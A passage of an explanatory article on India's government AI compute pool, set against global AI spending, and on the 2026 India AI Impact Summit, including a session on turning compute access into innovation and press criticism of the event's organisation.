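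The programme is small by the essay's own numbers. An Nvidia H100, one of the most sought-after chips, cost up to $40,000. If all 38,000 chips in India's pool were H100s at that price, they would be worth about $1.5 billion, about a thousandth of Gartner's forecast for global AI spending that year. The five data centres that OpenAI and Oracle were planning would hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. India's pool can help universities and start-ups train smaller models, including ones for Indian languages, but it can't enable the country to match the leading American companies.

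At another session of the summit, speakers discussed how to turn access to computing power into useful innovation, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Session Highlights Shift from Compute Access*, published by NeGD, the Indian government's digital services agency. They wanted companies to design their infrastructure and software around particular tasks. This is close to Mint's advice in December that businesses should begin with the problem.

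The newsletter's issue on the summit had a more critical headline, "Ops need to match Optics". Mint published it near the end of the event, which the organisers had extended to six days, when "global leaders" were about to leave. The complaint had some basis, since long queues and confusion on the first day led the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, to apologise, and a private university had to give up its stand after presenting a Chinese-made robot dog as its own.
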